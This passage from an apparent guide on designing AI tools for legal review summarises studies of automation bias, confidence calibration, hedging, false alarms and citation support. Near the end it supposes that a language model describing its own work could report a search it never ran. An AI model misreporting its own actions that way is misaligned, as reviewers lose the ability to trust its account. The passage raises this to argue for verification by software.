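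The study's set-up may explain part of the gap between flags and recommendations. The recommendation groups got advice on every call, favouring either the police or medical help, whereas the flag groups saw nothing when the model favoured medical help. The ratios for recommendations therefore compare two opposing pieces of advice, while those for flags compare a flag with no flag.

The results on race are also weaker than they first look. Clinicians' ratio for African-American men was 1.54 with biased recommendations and 1.12 with biased flags, but the confidence intervals (1.06 to 2.25 and 0.76 to 1.65) overlap considerably. The evidence that people followed biased flags less than biased recommendations is much stronger, because the intervals for that comparison don't overlap for either group.

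The study measured whether people followed the advice and whether they treated groups differently, but not whether each decision was right, so it doesn't show that flags lead to better decisions overall. Participants answered online, did no legal work and had only two choices, while a lawyer dealing with clause 11 has dozens. The summaries also stated race and religion openly, which might not trigger the same prejudices as a name or an accent.

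### A trial in which recommendations helped

Recommendations did better in an experiment on emergency care. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 35 surgeons, physicians and other medical providers from six American health systems on 12 cases of injured children. They based the cases on real patients and chose ones where the right treatment was hard to judge. For each case, participants listened to a report of about 90 seconds, then had 30 more seconds to finish deciding whether to give a blood transfusion and whether to call for neurosurgery.

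Each participant handled three cases without AI. In three others, a display collected the child's vital signs and examination findings as the report went on, and flagged abnormal vital signs. In the remaining six, the display also gave a risk prediction and recommendations at the end. The researchers simulated the AI to control its errors, and made a quarter of the recommendations wrong. They told participants only that the system could occasionally make mistakes.

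| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information and recommendations, against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21–2.70 |
| Information alone, against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79–1.98 |
| Information and recommendations, against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96–2.14 |

Only the first of these differences was statistically significant, so the experiment supports giving information and recommendations over no AI support. It doesn't show that recommendations improve on well-organised information.

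The wrong recommendations did little damage. When participants saw one, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 2 of 71 decisions. After seeing a correct one, they switched from wrong to right in 15 of 203. Timing probably helped, because many participants had already answered when the recommendation appeared, and in about a third of decisions they had moved on to the next case.

Participants were not detectably more accurate when the recommendation was right than when it was wrong. Right recommendations should have helped more if participants had benefited by following the advice. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that a conflicting recommendation made people reconsider, and one emergency physician reported that even a wrong one was useful for that reason.

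Chance may also have played a part. Of the final answers that participants chose during the spoken report, 64% were right in the cases with recommendations and 55% in the cases with information alone, although the displays were identical up to that point. Some of that gap, but probably not all of it, arises because the 64% figure excludes people who later revised a wrong answer.

Physicians disagreed about what they wanted. While the researchers were designing the display, one physician complained that a "medium risk" label would raise the question "is it recommended, or is it not?" In the experiment, 18 participants considered the recommendations and 12 ignored them. Some feared legal trouble if they overrode the system and the patient did badly.

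Hardly anyone worried about displaying information, which one surgical resident expected to be "pretty objective". But a display can also mislead by stressing the wrong fact or leaving one out, and people may check it less carefully because it gives no advice. Mastrianni and colleagues propose showing which information is missing. For clause 11, the flag could end with "Schedules 1 to 4 not checked", which would show the lawyer where to find the tool's mistake.

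### When weaker advice is better

The two experiments' results are compatible if a less forceful form reduces the influence of good advice as well as bad. Whether that helps depends on who is usually right when the tool and the professional disagree.

Suppose a lawyer and a tool each answer a yes-or-no question about 100 clauses and disagree on 16. The tool is right on 12 of those and the lawyer on 4. If the tool gives recommendations and she switches to its answer in three of every four disagreements, she corrects 9 of her own errors and adopts 3 of the tool's, a net gain of 6 correct answers. If it gives flags and she switches in one of every four, the net gain is 2. With a worse tool that is right on 4 of the 16, she would have a net loss of 6 correct answers with recommendations and 2 with flags.

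If the tool is right in *g* disagreements, the professional is right in *b*, and she defers to the tool in a share *f* of them, the net gain is *f* × (*g* − *b*). A more persuasive form raises *f*, so it helps when *g* is larger than *b* and does harm when *g* is smaller.

In the trauma experiment, participants without AI were right a little over half the time on these difficult cases, while the recommendations were right three-quarters of the time, so the tool probably had the better answer in most disagreements. In the hotline experiment, the biased model influenced people whose decisions had shown no measurable bias without it.

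The formula assumes that the professional defers to good and bad advice equally often. Ideally, the form of the advice would make her defer more often when the tool is right. Flags may have done this for the clinicians in the hotline experiment, who followed unbiased flags (1.57) more than biased ones (0.87) but followed both kinds of recommendation about equally (2.74 and 2.82). The evidence is weak because the intervals for the two kinds of flag overlap. Non-experts largely ignored both kinds of flag.

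A firm can't work out *g* or *b* from a vendor's accuracy figure. A tool that is right about 95% of clauses may still be wrong about most of the clauses where an experienced lawyer would disagree with it. To estimate *g* and *b*, the firm would have to ask its lawyers to answer a sample without the tool and have someone senior settle the disagreements.

### What physicians missed in finished drafts

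More than 100 American health systems use generative AI to draft replies to patients' messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. A physician is supposed to check and edit each reply before sending it.

Biro and colleagues tested this kind of review in a simulation published in 2025, which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. One reply had a typing error in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of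 diabetes.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. On average they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four. Only five noticed the problem in the reply about the child. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use.

Medical Economics reports that 35% to 45% of the physicians, or seven to nine people, sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited each faulty draft and still left the error in. The summaries don't describe those edits, but a record that a physician had edited a draft would have been poor evidence that she had checked its medical content.

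A finished draft makes this mistake easy. A physician replying from scratch has to work out what is wrong with the child, but if she is given a draft, she can just check whether it reads well, and a clear, kind message about stomach viruses does. Checking for awkward phrasing won't reveal the missing diagnosis, and fixing a sentence or two may leave her feeling that she has reviewed the reply.

Confident, well-written text may make automation bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Another possible cause, according to Biro and colleagues, is that the physicians became less vigilant as they went along because most of the drafts were fine.

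The study had only 20 participants and didn't compare drafts with any other form of AI output. It also had no group that wrote replies without AI, so it's unclear how many physicians would have missed the ketoacidosis anyway. The study is good evidence that physicians can let serious errors through in finished drafts, but it can't show how many of those errors a flag would have prevented.

Drafts carry this risk and may not save much time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a New York University study in which drafts cut about 20 seconds from a clinician's response time, though reviewing and editing might offset that gain. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) covers a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations with patients, which found that drafts often missed clinical context and could add to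 the editing work.

### Evidence from legal work

No published experiment seems to have given practising lawyers the same AI finding in different forms and compared how many errors they caught. The closest study, *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), gave 206 law students a task based on legal complaints and tested AI-written summaries and AI highlighting of passages in the complaint itself. It found that highlighting cut the time to complete the task by 30% compared with no AI. Like a flag, highlighting points to the source and leaves the reader to interpret it, while a summary gives the reader new text to rely on. But neither makes a recommendation, so the study doesn't settle whether a lawyer should get one.

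Other legal studies compare a single form of AI output with no AI. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built a tool for debt cases in which the creditor asks for a default judgment because the debtor never responded (*AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). For each of seven legal requirements, the tool recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and quotes the filings. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without it on 12 cases each. Students with the tool were 4.9 percentage points more accurate and spent 25.9% less time per requirement on average.

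The tool's benefit varied with the task. Students had to find the date of the last payment in the evidence to check whether a creditor had sued in time. With the tool, their accuracy on this task rose from 78% to 88%. The tool alone was 86% accurate, so the students weren't simply copying it. When they compared the sum requested with the sum in the original complaint, accuracy stayed at 90%, but the share of defective cases they caught rose from 58% to 95%. For the debtor's address, that share fell from 75% to 67%, a difference of only two cases. Worledge and colleagues suggest that such tools will help most where a person can verify an answer faster than find it.

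Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a test of something closer to a redline. About 100 law students worked through a series of tasks, and in the last one they used AI to revise their own memos. Weaker memos often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse. A partner who uses AI to revise a good associate's clause may likewise end up with a worse one.

The commercial case for redlines is that they save more labour than flags do. Axiom's *We were both wrong about legal AI. Here's what changed our minds* reports that a tool that listed contract issues saved essentially no time, because somebody still had to do the drafting, whereas a redline that used to take two and a half hours "might" now take twenty minutes. This is an anecdote from a company that sells legal services, but the objection to flags is believable. A buyer should still ask whether the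 twenty minutes include reading the schedules, because some of the saving could come from skipping them.

AI tools can write competent contracts. LawNext's *AI tools match or exceed human lawyers in contract drafting benchmark study* (2025) describes a comparison of 13 tools with human lawyers on 30 drafting tasks. The best tool, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a reliable first draft 73.3% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the lawyers overall and 70% for the best lawyer. At that rate, more than a quarter of the tool's drafts would have needed correction, though newer models may well do better. A drafting score also doesn't measure whether a reviewing lawyer would notice which drafts need correction.

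*ContraVis* (2026) describes a tool that points out possible contradictions in contracts. Three lawyers from a Brazilian firm tried it in sessions of about half an hour and explained why each suggestion was or wasn't a real contradiction. This is a sensible way to improve a product, but three lawyers are too few to show which form of output catches more errors.

### Matching the form to the task

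With so little direct evidence from law, a designer has to reason from the medical experiments and from what each task requires.

A flag is the safest choice when the answer depends on the rest of the deal and the lawyer probably knows more about the deal than the tool can take into account. This is true of most heavily negotiated clauses, including the hospital's liability cap. The flag should state a fact that she can check against the contract, such as "no exception for data breaches". A label such as "high risk" gives a conclusion, and she may not be able to tell what it is based on. Flags should also be selective, because a tool that marks thirty out of forty clauses saves her little reading.

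A list of options suits choices that depend on what the client wants. A hospital, for example, might prefer to insure against a breach if it needs the software next month and the supplier won't negotiate. A list can still narrow the professional's thinking, because she may never consider a course that the tool left out. Leaving room for her to add another option reduces that risk a little.

A recommendation works best on a narrow question whose answer a lawyer can confirm faster than she could find it. One example is whether a creditor sued within four years of the last payment, provided the tool shows her where it found the date. The firm should also have some evidence that the tool is usually right when it disagrees with the firm's lawyers. Without that evidence, a flag is the better default, although it will sometimes withhold good advice.

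Finished drafts are easiest to justify for routine text that the firm's lawyers have approved, such as a standard confidentiality clause. The lawyers have already made the legal judgement, so the reviewer mainly has to check that the clause fits the contract. A draft that makes new judgements needs the same scrutiny as a recommendation but is likely to get less.

A tool can also combine the forms. For clause 11, it could first flag the cap and let the lawyer decide what to ask for. If she chose an exception for data breaches and a higher cap for everything else, it could then write the redline but leave the number of months blank. She would save most of the typing but would still have to decide how much cover the hospital needed before sending the clause. The blank wouldn't prompt her to check Schedule 3, so the tool should still list the parts of the contract it hadn't checked.

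## Saying how sure the tool is

Whether a tool gives a lawyer a flag or a finished draft, she has to judge how likely the output is to be right. Some tools attach a label such as "very likely" or a figure such as 90%. Others only write in a confident tone, and she has to guess whether that confidence is justified.

### Checking a label against results

Calibration is how closely a tool's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a contract-review tool marks 100 findings "very likely", which its manual defines as a 90% chance of being right. A senior lawyer checks all 100 and finds that 65 are right, so the label overstates the tool's accuracy by about 25 percentage points. That result is consistent with a true rate between about 55% and 74%. A smaller sample with the same proportion right, 13 out of 20, would give a wider range of about 43% to 82%.

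The firm then checks the tool's other labels.

| Label | Stated chance | Findings | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90% | 100 | 65 | 65% | 25 points too high |
| Likely | 70% | 60 | 42 | 70% | None |
| Possible | 40% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 20 points too low |

The tool's stated confidence averaged 74%, and 65.5% of its findings were right. The gap is only 8.5 points because the underconfidence in the bottom row offsets some of the overconfidence in the top one. Researchers often use expected calibration error, which averages the sizes of the gaps regardless of direction, weighted by the number of findings in each row. Here it is (100 × 25 + 60 × 0 + 40 × 20) ÷ 200 = 16.5 points.

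The overall gap of 25 points can still hide overconfidence on hard questions. Suppose 50 of the "very likely" findings concern notice periods and 46 of them are right, while the other 50 concern enforceability and only 19 are right. The label is then about right for notice periods (92%) but 52 points too high for enforceability (38%). A lawyer who discounted every finding by 25 points would still trust the enforceability findings far too much. The firm should calculate the gap separately for each kind of question it cares about.

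Language models tend to be most overconfident on the hardest questions, which are the ones lawyers most need help with. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from the American law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right, but mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions. In another test, the models guessed a person's age at death and estimated the chance that the guess was within a given margin. For the narrowest margin, they estimated 34.2% on average, but the real chance was 9.6%.

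### How well newer models do

Tests from 2026 show large differences between models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave one leading model from each of six companies 41 questions about invented finance documents. Each model answered each question three times and rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence at 90 or above for all 123 of its answers. Its average rating was 98.5, but 82.9% of the answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave more accurate ratings. Its answers rated 90 or above had an average rating of 94.5, and 94.8% of them were right.

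Fable 5's ratings could also help a reviewer decide what to check. After Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folder, Fable 5 gave 118 answers with a usable rating, and 23 were wrong. The 37 answers rated below 90 included 14 of those errors, so a reviewer who checked only that third of the answers could have found about 60% of the errors. GPT-5.6 Sol rated nearly everything in the nineties, so its ratings would have been little help in choosing what to check.

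The study has a single author, who works for a company. Its automatic grader sometimes marked correct answers wrong because of their wording, so some of the apparent overconfidence may come from the grading. At first, 72% of the models' wrong answers had confidence ratings of 80 or above, but a provisional regrading cut that share to about half.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given with 90% confidence scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if right and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if wrong, so confident errors are expensive. Lower is better, though a model can also improve its score by getting more answers right.

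Someone who guessed among four options and reported 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, while five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, although it was one of the newest Google models in the test. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident. The questions were puzzles, such as naming the fifth word of a chapter in a novel, so the ranking may not hold for contracts.

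Weaker models can be much more overconfident. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, a 2026 reliability audit, covers models that got only 16% to 29% right on a hard test with ten options per question. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy. A firm that picks a cheaper model should test its confidence labels as well as its answers.

These gaps may exist partly because a model's stated confidence draws little on the internal signals that track accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports finding such a signal, which was almost unrelated to the confidence the models stated. Steering the stated figure to match the internal signal reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. A developer with access to a model's internals could try this, but a law firm usually lacks that access.

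None of these tests used questions from legal practice, and the logic problems resemble such questions only loosely. A buyer should ask the vendor for results from the model version it would use, on documents like its own, and ask for new results whenever the vendor changes the model.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A well-calibrated label can still be useless to a reviewer. If a tool is right about 80% of clauses and puts "80%" beside every finding, it is perfectly calibrated, but she can't tell from the labels which findings to check first. She needs the tool to give higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones, which researchers call discrimination.

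The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), language models typically score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Reviewers can therefore reasonably use a model's confidence to decide what to check first, but they can't rely on it to tell them what is safe to skip.

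### What readers conclude from an explanation

A model can have information about how likely its answer is to be correct that doesn't reach the reader. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 American adults answers from three older language models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They measured the models' confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers, which users don't normally see.

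When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they generally overestimated how often the answers were right. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with about 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and the length of the explanation. Both changed how much people believed the answer. For one model, the long explanations had a median of 115 words, the short ones had 34, and answers with no explanation had about 9. Longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. A tool that adds three paragraphs of reasoning to every finding could make a lawyer more confident in all of them, including the wrong ones.

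The researchers then simulated a tool whose wording matched its confidence by keeping only the responses where the wording a person had seen happened to fit the model's internal confidence. People's estimates became better calibrated and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers didn't improve. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to replace it. A lawyer who sees a doubtful finding can read the contract or look up the case, so matched wording might help her more than it helped them.

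Small differences in phrasing strongly affect how much readers rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, a study by Zhou and colleagues (2024), people relied on answers to trivia questions 4% of the time when the answer opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". If a language model picks these phrases for style, readers' reliance will vary for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A designer should limit the tool to a few labels and show beside each one how often answers with that label were correct in testing.

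### What a hedge gains and costs

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges with 404 people recruited online. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four.

One of the AI groups saw no hedges. In the other two, half the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

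| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy, compared with answers without hedges. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. Even with hedges, people did no better than those who had no AI, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

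An exploratory analysis separates the benefit of hedging from its drawback by comparing answers with and without a hedge within each of the two groups.

| Wording | Followed a wrong answer, without and with a hedge | Rejected a right answer, without and with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 56.4% and 48.0% | 7.8% and 10.8% |
| Impersonal | 67.2% and 52.0% | 5.2% and 16.9% |

Both first-person and impersonal hedges reduced over-reliance by more than they increased under-reliance, but impersonal hedges led readers to reject more right answers. This balance depends on the AI being wrong half the time. If the same rates applied to a tool that is right nine times in ten and hedges 100 answers at random, first-person hedges would stop readers from accepting about one wrong answer and make them reject about three right ones. Impersonal hedges would stop them from accepting one or two wrong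 answers and make them reject ten or eleven right ones. Hedging an accurate tool's answers therefore helps only if the hedges fall mainly on the wrong ones.

The two wordings also led people to explain the uncertainty differently. Readers of impersonal hedges more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources (51.5%, against 41.3% for first-person hedges). Readers of first-person hedges more often blamed the AI's limits (20.7%, against 7.4%). Lawyers would have good reason to draw the same distinction, because "It is unclear whether the clause is enforceable" sounds as if the courts disagree, when the tool may have failed to find the leading case.

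Participants in both this experiment and the one by Steyvers and colleagues were lay people. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most of their participants couldn't answer unaided. A lawyer might know enough to reject a confident mistake, or might be so used to cautious language that she hardly notices a hedge. Neither experiment can show which is more likely. A firm can test this by giving its own lawyers hedged and unhedged findings with known answers.

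### Warnings on every page

A general notice that AI can make mistakes doesn't help a lawyer choose which findings to check, because it appears under each one, right or wrong.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on people who use AI advice. It found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it considered. In one trial it cites, a warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far medical students followed ChatGPT's advice on diagnosis. Because the participants were medical students, this trial is closer to professional work than the experiments with lay people.

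Blanchard and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which 400 people solved law school admission problems and estimated quantities from images. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words the model was unsure about, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but people generally got no better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad. Some became more confident after a poor decision.

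People may stop noticing a warning they see all day. These studies measured whether warnings changed what people did, but not whether people still noticed the warnings after weeks of use. A firm could check by asking lawyers who have used a tool for a month to recall its warning.

More specific warnings seem to work better. The review cites work by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people find its errors in three kinds of task. A lease-review tool could display "In testing, this tool missed one in five rent changes made by a later amendment" only beside rent figures, so a lawyer would know to look for amendments. If the company's insurers or lawyers still want the general notice, it can appear once, when the user opens the tool.

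### When most flags are false alarms

A tool can also mislead by flagging too much. Suppose a lawyer working on an acquisition has 1,000 contract clauses to review, 50 of which contain problems. The tool flags 45 of the 50 problem clauses (90%) and 95 of the 950 sound ones (10%). Only 45 of its 140 flags (32%) are right.

The share of a tool's flags that are right is *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of clauses with problems, *s* is the share of those that the tool flags, and *f* is the share of sound clauses that it flags by mistake. The result depends heavily on *p*. If only 10 of 1,000 clauses had problems, a tool that flags 90% of problem clauses and 10% of sound ones would raise 108 flags, and 9 of them (8%) would be right.

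This tool handles 900 of the 1,000 clauses correctly, so a vendor could truthfully call it 90% accurate. But a tool that flagged nothing would be 95% accurate, because only 50 of the clauses have problems. Buyers should ask what share of the tool's flags were right, what share of the problems it missed, and what kind of documents it was tested on.

The designer can reduce false alarms by setting a stricter threshold, so that the tool flags a clause only when the signs of a problem are stronger.

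| Setting | Flags | Real problems flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Problems missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: flags 90% of problems and 10% of sound clauses | 140 | 45 | 95 | 32% | 5 |
| Strict: flags 70% of problems and 2% of sound clauses | 54 | 35 | 19 | 65% | 15 |

The strict setting gives the lawyer 86 fewer flags to check but misses 10 more problems. If each flag takes five minutes to check, she saves a little over seven hours, or 43 minutes for every extra problem missed. She would spend 43 minutes to find a clause that lets a major customer cancel when the company changes hands, but not to find a wrong cross-reference. The threshold should therefore depend on how serious the problem is.

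This calculation assumes she checks the last flag as carefully as the first. After dozens of false alarms, she may start dismissing flags without reading the clause, and she would then miss some of the problems the lenient setting was meant to catch.

The tool could instead show the flags in two groups. The 54 that pass the strict threshold would come first, labelled "about two in three of these are real problems". The other 86 would follow, labelled "about one in nine". She could check both groups on an important deal and only the first on a routine one. The figures in the labels would have to come from tests on similar contracts, because the share of flags that are real depends on how many problems the contracts contain.

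### Putting the doubt into the finding

For a single finding, a confidence label is less useful than a statement of what might be wrong with it. A tool can produce one in four steps:

1. State the conclusion as strongly as the basis allows. If the contract gives a notice period of 30 days, the tool should say so without "may" or "appears".
2. Name the specific doubt, and say whether it concerns the facts, the law or the tool's own search.
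3. Say what fact or source would settle it.
4. Give no answer where the tool has no basis for one.

Suppose a tenant has emailed its landlord to end a lease early, and the landlord's lawyer asks whether the notice was valid. Clause 18 requires notice "by hand or courier to the Landlord's office". A later letter between the parties allows email for "routine communications".

| Version | What the lawyer reads |
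|---|---|
| Overconfident | The tenant's notice was invalid, and the lease remains in force. |
| Over-hedged | It is possible that the notice may not have been valid, although this could depend on the circumstances and the applicable law. AI can make mistakes. Please verify this answer. |
| Usable | The notice was probably invalid, because clause 18 requires delivery "by hand or courier" and the tenant used email. The main doubt is whether the later letter, which allows email for "routine communications", covers a notice ending the lease. Earlier notices that the parties accepted by email might help to settle this. This search did not cover court decisions on similar wording. |

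The overconfident version gives the lawyer no reason to look for the letter. The over-hedged version would fit almost any question about any notice, so she would have to start from the beginning. The usable version gives a clear answer and two next steps: asking the client about earlier emails and searching for cases. She can also check the quoted words against the documents, which is easier if the tool tags each statement with its source.

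The designer should base the word "probably" on the tool's test results on similar questions, and drop it if findings with that label turn out to be right only half the time. The statement of doubt should also be short. Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone made people more confident, and a long discussion of every remote possibility would make the letter that matters harder to find.

Some of the hedged explanations that Steyvers and colleagues showed people gave a reason for the doubt, but the researchers didn't measure the effect of the reason. The hedges that Kim and colleagues tested gave no reason. The case for this format therefore rests mostly on what a reviewer needs in order to check a finding, with indirect support from research on describing where an AI fails. One weakness of the format is that a model can invent a plausible doubt as easily as a plausible answer. A lawyer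 who spends an hour on a made-up objection has lost the time the tool saved her, so a firm should test the doubts as well as the conclusions.

### When the tool should give no answer

Language models often answer when they have little basis for doing so. In Sánchez's finance test, no model ever declined to answer, although declining earned no credit.

Designers could have a tool withhold any answer whose confidence falls below some level, but it would also withhold many correct answers, because confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* gives an example in which reducing a model's error rate from 25% to 5% requires discarding more than half of its valid answers. Out of 100 questions, a lawyer would get fewer than 40 answers, about two of them wrong, and would have to handle the other 60 or more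 herself. That could be worthwhile if a mistake would do serious harm. For most work, she would be better off getting the uncertain answers too, with the uncertainty stated.

Some reasons to withhold an answer don't depend on the model's confidence. Ordinary software can check whether the upload is missing a schedule mentioned in the contract, whether a scanned page is unreadable, or whether the database lacks the courts of the state in question. A designer can block the answer in any of these cases, even when the model's confidence is high.

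The lawyer still needs to know why the tool gave no answer. "Unable to assist with this request" could mean that the law is unsettled, that a file failed to load or that the question broke a usage rule. A better message would be "I can't answer the question about the rent increase because clause 6 refers to Schedule 2, which is not in the uploaded file." She can then ask the client for Schedule 2.

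## Giving the reviewer sources that can be checked

A lawyer can use a confidence label or a stated doubt to decide which findings to check first. How long each check takes and which errors she can find depend on the sources the tool gives her.

### Levels of support

Suppose a lawyer represents a sales manager whose employer dismissed him without cause. The employer paid him six months' severance and now wants to enforce his non-compete clause. An AI tool reports that courts in the state don't enforce these clauses against employees dismissed without cause.

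The tool could leave that claim unsupported, leaving the lawyer to do the research herself. It could name a source, here the invented case of *Harlow v. Dent*. It could link that name to the decision, or to the exact paragraph, which lawyers call a pinpoint. It could also print the court's words beside the claim: "We decline to enforce the covenant where the employer ended the employment without cause and paid no severance."

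The lawyer can see from the quotation within seconds that the tool has overstated the holding, because the court relied partly on the lack of severance and her client received six months' pay. If she had only the case name, she would have to find the decision and read it until she reached that sentence.

| Support | Invented source | Misquotation | Misstated holding | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
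| None | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Named source | Found by looking it up | Found by searching the full decision | Found by reading the decision | Hidden |
| Link | Found in one click | Found by searching the full decision | Found by reading the decision | Hidden |
| Pinpoint passage | Found in one click | Found by comparing a paragraph | Usually found by reading a paragraph | Hidden |
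| Quoted passage with a link | Found in one click | Found in one click | Often found at a glance | Hidden |

Whatever level of support the AI provides for a finding, checking it won't show the reviewer what the AI left out. If the state's highest court overruled *Harlow* last year and the AI didn't mention it, the link to the case will still work and the quotation will still be accurate.

The quotation needs a link because a language model can invent a judge's words as easily as it can invent a case. In a safer design, the model chooses the passage and ordinary software copies the text from the stored decision.

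Even an accurate quotation can mislead if the tool cuts it short. If this one stopped after "without cause", it would seem to support the claim completely. In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, an AI system checked the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. The system quoted part of a headline as support for the claim, but left out the part denying that a professor had said this. A tool should therefore show at least the whole sentence, and preferably the sentences around it.

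### Tests of legal research tools

*Hallucination-Free?*, by Magesh and colleagues, is the best-known test of commercial legal research tools and covered products sold in 2024. Williams reports that the tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries, although vendors had promoted some of them as less likely to invent information.

Magesh and colleagues judged separately whether an answer was correct and whether it was properly grounded, meaning that its sources supported it. Suppose a tool correctly says that a tenant has 14 days to respond to a notice, but cites a case about a different notice. The answer is correct but badly grounded. A lawyer who copies it into a brief will state the law accurately but cite a case that doesn't support her. Counting only wrong answers would miss this failure.

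The 17–33% range shouldn't be used as an error rate for products on sale in 2026. Williams describes the study as a snapshot of a few products on one set of questions, with no breakdown by jurisdiction or type of document. The study does show that a tool connected to a real legal database can still cite sources that don't support its answers.

Williams describes a later study by Salinas and colleagues in which law professors compared AI answers on contract law with answers by other professors, and generally preferred the AI's. But the professors judged which answer would be better for students, not whether each answer and its citations were correct.

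*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested whether AI can check citations by inserting errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asking AI systems to find them. It also found that the rate of invented or false citations had not fallen consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT.

The best system had an F1 score of 68.8%. F1 combines the share of bad citations that a system finds (recall) with the share of its warnings that are right (precision):

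F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A system with 68.8% on both measures would miss nearly a third of the bad citations, and nearly a third of its warnings would be false. Williams reports that the system with the highest recall found 83% of the errors but flagged more good citations than bad ones.

The systems reliably found non-existent cases and mismatched names. They were much worse at finding wrong page references and cases that the brief had misrepresented. A lawyer needs only one click to see that a case doesn't exist, so automated checking helped least with the errors that take her longest to find. For now, a firm can use such a checker to screen for invented cases, but a person still has to compare each claim with the passage it relies on.

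Page references are also hard to check because public legal databases often lack the official page numbers. A tool that relies on these databases could link to the quoted words instead of a page.

### Making omissions easier to find

A tool can't list the authorities it failed to find, but it can list the searches it ran and the sources it couldn't reach. For the sales manager's case, the list might look like this:

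| Item | What the tool reports |
|---|---|
| Searches | "non-compete" with "without cause"; "non-competition" with "dismissal" |
| Courts and dates | State appellate decisions from January 2000 to June 2026 |
| Results | 48 decisions found, 12 read in full |
| Sources not reached | Trial court orders; decisions since 1 July 2026 |
| Checks not done | Later decisions citing *Harlow v. Dent* |

An employment lawyer may notice that neither search used "restrictive covenant", a common term for clauses of this kind. If the decision overruling *Harlow* uses only that term, searching for it should find the decision. She could also find it by doing the check the tool skipped. A lawyer who doesn't know the other term can still act on the last row.

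The list of searches should come from the software that ran them, because a language model describing its own work could include a search it never made. The list should also be short, with the full record one click away.

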